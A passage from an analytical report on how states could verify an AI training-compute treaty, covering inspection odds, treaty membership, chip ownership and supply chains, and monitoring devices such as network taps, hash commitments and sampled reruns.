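The percentages in the table also apply only if the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive. That is a fair assumption for undeclared chips, but not for a training run, which ends. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s at one declared site secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, which takes 29 days. If the 18 visits are spread evenly over the year, inspectors make only about 1.4 visits across all 100 sites in that time, and the chance that one of them is to the right site is about 1.4%. With 10,000 chips, the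 run takes about 290 days and the chance rises to 14%. Inspectors who come later may find traces of the run if the operator has left any.

Finding a forbidden run afterwards would not meet Nitze's test, which requires a response that denies the violator the benefit. Daley writes that a regime that discovers such a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A government that discovered a hidden batch of SS-20s could at least demand that the owner destroy them in front of inspectors, but it could not do this with a model that the owner might already have copied.

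The useful warning time therefore ends when training ends, and the other side needs part of it to respond. If responding took three months, for instance to prepare a large run of its own, inspectors would have to discover a nine-month run within its first six months. Discovering a 29-day run on its first day would already be too late, so inspectors would have to notice the preparations, such as the delivery of 100,000 chips. Occasional visits can't meet this standard, whoever makes them. Inspectors or instruments would have to be in place the whole time, as American inspectors were at the factory gate in Votkinsk.

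Delays in record-keeping also use up warning time. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when a state does something, when it commits to a record of it, when the other side can check that record, and when the other side can respond. The inspecting state wants these steps to happen quickly, but the inspected state may want to hold its records back because old data reveal less. A treaty that let companies keep their records sealed for a year might be enough to detect a slow build-up, but it would be useless for stopping a particular run.

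Another approach is to make the finished model harder to remove from the data centre. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that encrypts everything leaving the building with keys from both governments, so that neither can read a copied file without the other. Discovering a violation after training could then still leave time to respond. The safeguard would work only at sites that both sides monitor closely, so a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to train its model elsewhere.

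Late discovery can still help, however. Serving a model to millions of users takes many chips, and other countries could cut off supplies or lift their own limits before the violator had gained much. The delay would harm those countries most if the model could do damage on a few hundred chips, for example by finding ways into a rival's computer networks.

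## How the number of parties affects who inspects

In the worked example above, one rival made 18 visits a year to a state with 100 data centres. If nine states each made 18 visits, the host would receive 162 a year, or about three a week. Supporters of a central inspectorate often begin their argument with this problem. How soon it becomes unmanageable depends on whether states can share inspections, and on how many states an AI treaty needs.

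In a treaty with n parties, each can inspect the n − 1 others, which makes

n(n − 1) inspecting pairs.

If every state inspects every other, two states have 2 inspecting relationships (American inspections of China and Chinese inspections of the United States count separately), ten have 90 and thirty have 870. The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would have 37,056. A central agency needs only one inspecting relationship with each party, so it would have 30 with thirty states.

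The formula somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because it counts every inspection a treaty allows, including those no state wants to carry out. Portugal, for example, has little interest in inspecting Norway's tanks. But the formula explains why negotiators might turn to an agency as more states join a treaty, and the historical record partly supports this.

### What past treaties did

The best evidence is the database of 99 compliance mechanisms from which Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew their three models of inspector. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains it. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking compliance, and a treaty can contain several. For each mechanism, the database records whether the treaty is bilateral or multilateral, who inspects, what the inspectors check (an initial declaration, an update, a suspected violation or the completion of a task) and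 how far their access extends.

Chennery and colleagues trace the mechanisms to 31 agreements. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), but in only 53% of the 38 multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty inspects in another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body inspects in the remaining 21%.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties for the same mechanisms, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the percentages, which both teams calculate from the mechanisms. They emphasise that institutions do the inspecting about ten times as often in multilateral treaties as in bilateral ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections, whereas two parties can manage to inspect each other. That is probably part of the explanation, but the parties do their own inspecting in slightly more than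 half of the multilateral mechanisms, so having more than two parties has not usually forced negotiators to create an agency.

Nine of the 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors allow challenge inspections, compared with four of the 78 in which states inspect each other. Institutional inspectors also tend to have access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other tend to examine individual items more closely. For AI, wide access would help most in investigating a suspected secret data centre, and close examination would help most in counting the chips in a declared one. But the data cover rights on paper, which states may never use, just as they have never used their right to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

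These percentages do not establish a general rule of arms control, partly because the 99 mechanisms were not all chosen independently. American and Soviet negotiators reused much of the INF procedure in START, which raised the count of bilateral mechanisms but added little evidence about how other pairs of countries would behave. Rivalry, weapon type and number of parties also vary together. The best-known bilateral treaties are between two nuclear rivals and limit missiles, which inspectors can count, while the large multilateral ones cover things like chemicals and civilian nuclear material. To separate these influences, a researcher would want several bilateral treaties between friendly states and several multilateral treaties on missiles, but there have been hardly any of either.

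The work was also done quickly, by more than 20 teams at a two-day online event, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. At least one result looks wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses protecting national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties, but Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which had 30 parties, contains both. Either the data omit that treaty or the coding missed the article. Omitting the treaty would matter because it is the most important case of many states inspecting each other.

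### Scoring the treaties

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the same database to score 31 agreements on how intensively the parties verify them. Their 0-to-100 scale combines six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections start automatically, and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means have lower weights, because the team regards them as institutional design that does not directly verify anything. Readers can choose other weights in an interactive tool.

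| Agreement | Score | Parties | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Two at signing, later five | The parties |
| New START | 56.84 | Two | The parties |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Two at signing | The parties |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | Seven states and the EU | The IAEA |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | 34 at its peak | The parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Almost 190 | No inspectors |
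| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | 29 with inspection rights | The parties |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the top four scores to political symmetry, meaning both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. They also conclude that multilateral settings lead to weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

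The Iran deal fits neither conclusion very well. It had seven participating states and was asymmetrical, since the IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear programme and the deal gave Iran no right to inspect anyone else's. It still comes within five points of the INF Treaty. This suggests that an agency can have nearly as much access as two rivals give each other, at least when powerful states want it to and the inspected state is weaker.

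The bottom of the table gives reason to doubt the score. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, yet it scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers go anywhere on the continent at any time. The scale rewards having many mechanisms, so a treaty with one broad right of inspection does badly. It also gives little weight to independence, which lowers the scores of treaties that use an agency. The score is a fair measure of how elaborate a verification system is, but not of whether the system would catch a state that cheats.

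### How thirty states inspected each other

The Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Twenty-two states signed it in 1990, 16 from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia brought the number to 30. The treaty had no central inspectorate. By the formula above, 30 parties make 870 inspecting pairs. The treaty would have been unworkable if each pair had needed its own programme of visits.

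The negotiators avoided this by fixing the number of inspections each state had to accept. The quota depended on how many military units and depots a state declared. Once the parties had made their reductions, it was 15% of those sites a year, so a state with 100 of them had to accept 15 routine inspections, whether three countries wanted to inspect it or 29. A new party therefore added its own quota to the total without changing anyone else's.

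Alliances dealt with the other half of the problem, deciding who would make the visits. Each group of states divided its inspections among its members. A NATO committee coordinated them so that two allies did not use their visits on the same base, and NATO kept a shared database of results. Allies also had little reason to inspect each other. The original 22 signatories formed 462 possible pairs of inspecting and inspected states, but only 192 of these joined a NATO state to a Warsaw Pact one. Because each side pooled its visits and findings, the treaty worked in some ways like a bilateral one. The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty took effect, but the inspections went ahead.

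The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 used a similar quota for flights. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's entire territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, Germany 12 and Portugal two. No state could take more than half of another's quota, which kept the United States from using all the flights over Russia. Any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight, so 34 governments could learn from a single flight.

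The Antarctic Treaty works without inspection quotas. Each of its 29 consultative parties, the states with a vote, can inspect any station, which makes 812 possible pairs of inspector and host. The parties have made only several dozen inspection tours since the early 1960s, often in joint teams, as when the United States and Russia inspected stations together in 2012. Distance and cost keep the number of tours down, and the stations contain little that hosts would want to hide. A treaty on data centres could not count on hosts being so relaxed, so it would probably need a quota.

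If thirty states joined an AI treaty and each had to accept 18 visits a year, there would be 540 visits in all, and each host would have the same burden as the United States or Russia had under New START. But 18 visits shared among 29 other states is about 0.6 each. A government would inspect any particular country's data centres less than once a year on average, and would have to rely on other governments' reports for the rest. A large treaty would therefore weaken the strongest reason for reciprocal verification, which is that leaders trust their own people.

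NATO members could accept this because they trusted each other's reports, or at least trusted them more than Moscow's. The parties to an AI treaty would divide less evenly. A treaty might have ten parties: China, the United States and eight American allies. Each would accept 18 visits, and no state could take more than half of another's quota, as under Open Skies. The other nine could fill China's quota and share the results. China could visit each of them nine times, 81 visits in all, but only nine would be in the United States, where most of the chips are. The other nine visits to the United States would go to its allies, who might never use them. Without the cap, China could make all 18 visits to the United States, but that might leave none for a country outside both camps, such as India.

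Pooling also needs an office to draw up the schedule, circulate reports and settle clashes. With thirty states taking part, that office may have a permanent staff and a common database. This arrangement would still differ from a central inspectorate in the way that matters most to governments, because the inspectors would work for their own countries, but it would save little money or bureaucracy.

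### Who owns the chips

All this would be irrelevant if a treaty between the United States and China covered nearly all the important chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports ownership figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The world's leading AI chips are equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

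Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. An agreement that covered those five American companies and every Chinese owner would apply to roughly three quarters of the total.

The remaining quarter, 3.36 million chips outside the named companies and China, would be enough for 33 clusters of 100,000, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. This overstates the danger, since many of the owners are probably American and the chips are spread across many buildings. But a treaty that didn't cover these chips would leave a third country free to do what the two founders had given up.

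Inspectors may have to travel outside the owner's home country, because American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips China makes itself) and some 18% to everyone else. China's share is higher here than in the ownership figures, which leave out smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

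AI data centre capacity is similarly concentrated when measured by electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share at 67% in 2024 and forecasts 73% in 2030. By then the United States, China and Britain would together have 81%, and the top ten countries 93%. The Chinese figure may well be too low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound. If the forecast is roughly right, a treaty among those ten countries would cover nearly all of the world's capacity with 90 inspecting pairs, far fewer than the CFE Treaty had.

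### Makers, hosts and middlemen

A treaty also needs the cooperation of countries that make chips but own few of them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC fabricates most of the chips and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few suppliers, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. States would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. They assume that each country carries out its controls properly, and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's controls.

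Most of the factories that would need monitoring are currently outside China. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States and China would therefore want access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea, and perhaps to ASML's sales records in the Netherlands.

These countries could admit inspectors without becoming inspecting parties themselves, as the European host states did under the INF Treaty. If the United States and China inspected each other and eight host countries, there would be 18 one-way inspection relationships, compared with 90 if all ten states inspected each other. The arrangement is efficient, but South Korea would have to open its factories to two foreign powers without the right to inspect theirs. A South Korean government might agree in return for a reliable supply of chips or access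 to the findings. It might also ask to become an inspecting party.

Taiwan is the hardest case. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, although SIPRI lists it as a party to the arms control agreements it has ratified. China regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would resist signing anything that treated it as an equal. Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into the factories its economy depends on. If only American inspectors went in, China would have to trust their count of the chips produced. An international agency might avoid this problem. The IAEA has inspected nuclear material in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan isn't a member, and China has tolerated this. An AI agency could count chips at TSMC's plants on similar terms, even if the United States and China did all the other inspecting themselves.

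Host countries matter for a different reason. They control access to the data centres on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators accounted for 48% of the investment overall and 56% of the investment in AI projects. The US government could press those companies to cooperate, but it can't admit a Chinese inspector to a building in Malaysia. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor its place of operation is enough to establish government control. An inspector might need the agreement of the host government, the company and the company's home government.

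The number of such hosts may grow quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totalling almost 24 gigawatts, compared with 13.8 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2024. Companies announce more data centres than they build, but even half of these projects would put a lot of compute outside the United States and China.

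Some countries would be needed mainly for their customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. A mismatch that large could lead inspectors to undeclared chips. To investigate it, they would need Malaysian customs officers to open their files, but Malaysia would not have to send inspectors of its own.

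### The threshold decides how many must join

The treaty's limit on training affects its membership as much as where the chips are. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, but that number ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, completing a run of 10²⁷ operations within a year takes about 79,000 H100s. Few countries have that many in one place. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes only 79, which would cost around $2.5 million at the price Scher and colleagues used. Dozens of governments and many universities could afford that.

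So a ban at 10²⁷ could begin with two parties and a few cooperative hosts, while a ban at 10²⁴ would need almost every country with a computer industry. But even at 10²⁷, so small a group would not be enough for long if algorithms improve threefold a year, because a model that needs 79,000 chips at signing would need fewer than 1,000 four years later. The founders would then have to bring in many more states, which by then would have more chips and could ask for more in return. They would do better to sign a first treaty that already includes shared quotas and a way for others to join, while they still own most of the hardware.

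## Whether two states could check each other's computing and training

Suppose a first treaty between only the United States and China has one rule, that neither may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without declaring the run in advance. Each government would want to know whether the other's declared runs are what it claims, whether anyone is carrying out a large undeclared run in the other's known data centres, and whether the other has large undeclared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. It also covers whether declared models have the properties a treaty requires, but that question doesn't arise when the only duty is to declare.

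The two governments could proceed in six steps. They would exchange lists of chips and sites, count and seal the hardware, install monitoring devices, record the computing work in a form nobody can alter, rerun a sample of that work, and search for undeclared sites.

### Lists, counts and seals

Companies already hold most of the information for the lists. Cloud providers record chip types, chip-hours and power draw to bill customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. But the records cover only each provider's own machines, so governments would also have to collect figures from companies and ministries that run their own chips. The two sides would have to agree on a common form and a definition of an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware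 would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave much AI work outside it. Two governments can settle these terms between themselves, as they did for missiles.

The lists should include fairly small sites, even if inspectors seldom visit them. A single site needs about 7,900 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may be able to train one model across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips and could finish the run in 29 days if the distance between them didn't slow the training.

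A state's list of its chips is an unverified claim. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the self-reporting already involved in European, American and Chinese rules does not replace outside checks. Scher and Thiergart think physical checks could begin immediately. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. They could also compare serial numbers with the list and seal server cabinets, much as the IAEA seals containers of uranium. These checks need no new technology and no third party.

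Chips, or small processors added beside them, might eventually report their location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within four milliseconds of a server's request is at most 400 km away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Until chips protect their keys better, people will have to count the chips themselves.

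### Monitoring devices

Inspectors who have only counted the chips at a site with 100,000 of them can't tell whether the chips are running chatbots or training an undeclared model. To find out, they need devices that record what the chips are doing.

Each state could best monitor the other's computing from inside the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but engineers designed them for debugging and they are weak against a determined state. The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a purpose-built meter, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough.

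Both sides would also have to trust such a meter. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. China would have good reason to distrust a treaty meter inside an Nvidia chip, as would the United States with one inside a Huawei chip.

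Harack and colleagues put more hope in devices outside the chip, which they think engineers might design, build and deploy after as little as several months of focused work. The simplest is a power meter, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that even a meter nobody can falsify can't rule out undeclared computing, because the operator controls how much energy each operation takes and how much the machines use for other purposes. The reading also doesn't confirm that the declared work ran at all. Suppose the declared work at a 100-megawatt site could plausibly have needed anything from 70 to 100 megawatts. Then up to 30% of the site might be doing something else. If the site has 100,000 H100s, that is roughly 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

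Baker and colleagues also describe network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors can compare this traffic with the work the host declared, which reveals much more than a power reading does.

Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging huge files of corrections to its numbers, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If a model has a trillion numbers and each correction takes one byte, sending one full set of corrections over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, and an ordinary training run exchanges many thousands of sets. Developers can compress the corrections and exchange them less often,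 so a slow link hampers training without ruling it out. Still, the method probably needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, which makes it attractive for sites that claim only to run finished models.

Even a simple tap contains electronics, and each government will suspect the other's. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could test the devices together, or make them together in a factory for older, simpler chips. Cankaya would avoid shared electronics. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

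In Cankaya's design, each government instead relies on devices it built itself. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives both sides identical copies of a signal, and each side checks the other's results against its own. The governments need to jointly inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment, none of which contains logic that someone could corrupt.

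These devices are useless if someone can tamper with the wiring. Cankaya assumes constant monitoring of the site's perimeter, the cables, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. The inspecting country would need cameras or guards at every large site, as the Americans had at the factory gate in Votkinsk. A third country could supply an extra tap, which a cheating host would also have to defeat, but the design works without one.

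Engineers have begun to build parts of this. The hardware firm amodo is making a pilot system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. These trials should show which designs are worth pursuing, although a few racks are much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

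### Records that nobody can rewrite

A network tap captures too many secrets to hand its data to a rival. The host can keep the data and give the other side only a hash, a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the data. Changing even one comma in the data changes the string completely, and nobody should be able to reconstruct the data from the string or find other data that gives the same string. If inspectors later ask for the data, the host therefore has to produce the original or fail the check.

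*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would do this for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In Cankaya's version, the tap computes the strings and sends them down a fibre that splits in two, so both governments receive the same strings. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the inspectors' device has sent out nothing else. The host also keeps an index of which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.

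Harack and colleagues regard networking and cryptographic commitments as very mature technologies. They are less sure how difficult, costly or slow it would be to fit out whole data centres, and call for more research. Each government can store the commitment strings, so a neutral archive would be convenient but not necessary.

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but the host may have described the record falsely from the start. If the index lists a week of traffic as coming from a chatbot, someone still has to check that it did.

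### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors can check the host's records by having a secure computer repeat some of the work. They pick committed records at random, and the host feeds the original data, software and model into the computer. The computer confirms that these match the commitments, repeats the calculation and reports whether the result agrees with the record. For a training run, it would start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy.

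Small samples go a long way here. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a secret run of 10²⁶ would take up about 8% of its chip-hours, and the host would have to cover those hours with false records. If inspectors rerun 60 chip-hours chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false record is

0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

For a state with a million chips, the same run takes up only 0.8% of the total, so inspectors would need about 600 reruns for similar odds. These odds are much better than 18 visits a year would give, but they assume that every false record fails its rerun and that the tap has captured all the traffic.

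Deciding where to put the computer is harder, because each government will expect the other to steal whatever goes into it or rig the result. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Both would check its hardware and software beforehand, so that they could trust its results and neither could take out the other's data. An inspecting state could also run secret tests there on the host's models.

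No such facility exists, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Its location would also be contentious, because the host country could seize it if the treaty collapsed. A neutral country would be a convenient host and would not need any say in the results.

Other designs do not need a computer that both rivals trust. Cankaya would put one machine from each side in a sealed environment at the host's own site. Both machines would rerun the same work, and no result would leave until their outputs matched. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three options. The host's machine could rerun the work inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors' machine could do so inside an enclosure that the host controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a calculation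 was correct without revealing anything about the data behind it. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback that could replace the sealed machines once the technique matures. Until then, states would largely have to choose between a shared building, which would be difficult to establish, and many guarded rooms.

A rerun can also give a different result even if the host is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if a chip adds from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A cheating host could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding, so the comparison becomes a simple pass or fail. The paper deals with inference, which means running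 finished models, but inspectors would want the same precision for training.

### Searching for undeclared sites

All these checks apply to sites that the host has declared. To find undeclared sites, each state would use its national technical means, which already exist and need nobody's permission.

Large data centres are fairly easy to spot from space. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites detect smaller ones much less reliably, because they are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. The smallest data centre that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year is close to the size at which satellites start to miss them. A state that deliberately hid a data centre might be able to conceal a considerably larger one, although 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide. These limits come from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

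Sales records are a better starting point than photographs for tracking AI chips. Epoch AI traced more than three quarters of the world's leading AI chips to named companies, but the facilities it has identified hold only about 15% of them. It looked only for very large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips over searching for secret buildings.

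People may notice a hidden data centre that satellites miss, because it needs builders, electricians and engineers. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

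A third party could make whistleblowing safer. An engineer who reports a secret cluster to a rival government risks prosecution as a spy. A treaty could oblige both states to protect anyone who reports to a neutral office instead, though a government set on punishing a whistleblower could probably find another pretext.

### How soon the scheme could work

The main estimates agree fairly well on what is ready.

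| Estimate | Ready or nearly ready | Still to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most other mechanisms, which need years of research |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Agreements to pool resources or share knowledge of risks | Rules on data centre computing, which states could verify after five years of serious effort |
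| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Security features in chips, network taps and sensors, which a state could probably get round for now |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, April 2026 | Cloud providers' records and rough power monitoring | Meters inside chips, including years of development and rollout |

Harack and colleagues seem the most optimistic, since elsewhere in their report they expect a robust system within "a few years" if key states make a serious effort. None of the four thinks two governments could verify the full rule today. Some of the estimates are getting old, and pilots and papers from 2026 have filled a few of the gaps.

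Scher and Thiergart argue that increased access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This clearly works for locating chips, because an inspector with a list can do the same job as a chip that reports its own position. The argument is weaker for checking what the chips are doing. Inspectors could sit in the control room and read the code and logs, but the host might still show them the wrong files. The main drawback is that they would learn how the host trains its models. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up human checks fairly quickly, but would not rely on them alone, because they create security problems and may be unreliable.

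*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and describes them as complementary. In a scheme like this one, oversight would mostly mean people, such as inspectors and auditors. Proof would mean commitments, reruns and, later, zero-knowledge proofs. Infrastructure would mean the chips, taps, meters and secure buildings that the evidence comes from.

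Oversight could start soonest but exposes the most. Proof exposes the least, but it is only as reliable as the device that captured the record, and the infrastructure for it will take the longest to build. Two governments would probably begin with inspectors and rely on them less as each device passed its tests. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

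Each country would also need specialists who can examine the other's equipment, and there are very few. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people from this field, who concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties.

The idea has supporters in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. But a government without its own experts has to trust its rival's devices or hire someone else to examine them, so it could hardly do without a third party.

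### Assurance and secrets

An optimistic article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. With existing cryptographic techniques, one side can run an agreed program on its private data, show the other only the result, and prove that the result is genuine.

Political scientists have found this trade-off much harder to escape. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast a missile silo, which is easy to see and has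 one purpose, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

Daley places AI somewhere between the two. A large cluster is as visible as a factory, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, scientists and an intelligence agency. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below the threshold may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work.

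Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the finding on compliance from everything else it picks up, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. Managed access already does some of this by hand. Cankaya's design tries to automate it by letting only hashes and agreed results leave the site and giving the host a copy of everything that leaves.

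In principle, a state needs to reveal very little. One yes-or-no answer a day comes to 365 bits a year, about as much information as a short line of text. But a rival can also learn from the pattern of the answers. Daley points out that it may be able to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless totals, and how reliable a country's computing is from records of broken chips. A government can combine this information with satellite images and job advertisements, and analyse it again years later with better AI.

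Daley expects a cycle in which the host restricts its data for fear of spying, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the host grows more afraid. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole treaty system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. The cryptography in the Lawfare argument can protect the contents of a calculation, but it does much less to protect the information exposed by having inspectors, cables and cameras in the building.

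An international agency doesn't solve this problem, as the UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) showed. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid part of what it had, and the inspectors came to depend on staff, equipment and intelligence that governments lent them, above all the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' operations as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq didn't let UN weapons inspectors return until late 2002. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own inspectors rather than borrowing them from governments.

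UNSCOM was an extreme case, because Iraq had just lost a war and had little say over who inspected it. But any agency that borrows experts and intelligence from powerful members runs a similar risk, and an AI agency might well have to borrow both. Under reciprocal verification, the host at least knows who the inspectors work for and can decide what to shield, whereas with an agency it has to guess who else will see their notes. Filtering the data before it leaves the building would protect the host in either case.

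### What a limit on computing misses

Two governments could carry out every step perfectly and still be surprised by a rival's AI. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the largest training run that need not be declared will produce a much more capable model each year. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, which Daley notes can add abilities without a new training run.

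The line between training and use is also becoming harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Negotiators would have to decide whether this computing counts towards the threshold. Cankaya doubts that any totals will be enough and wants evidence about each piece of work, so that a treaty could, for example, require developers to get models approved before using them even internally. Taps and reruns could support such a rule, unlike power meters and chip counts.

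Some AI developers would rather limit capability itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

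loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2.

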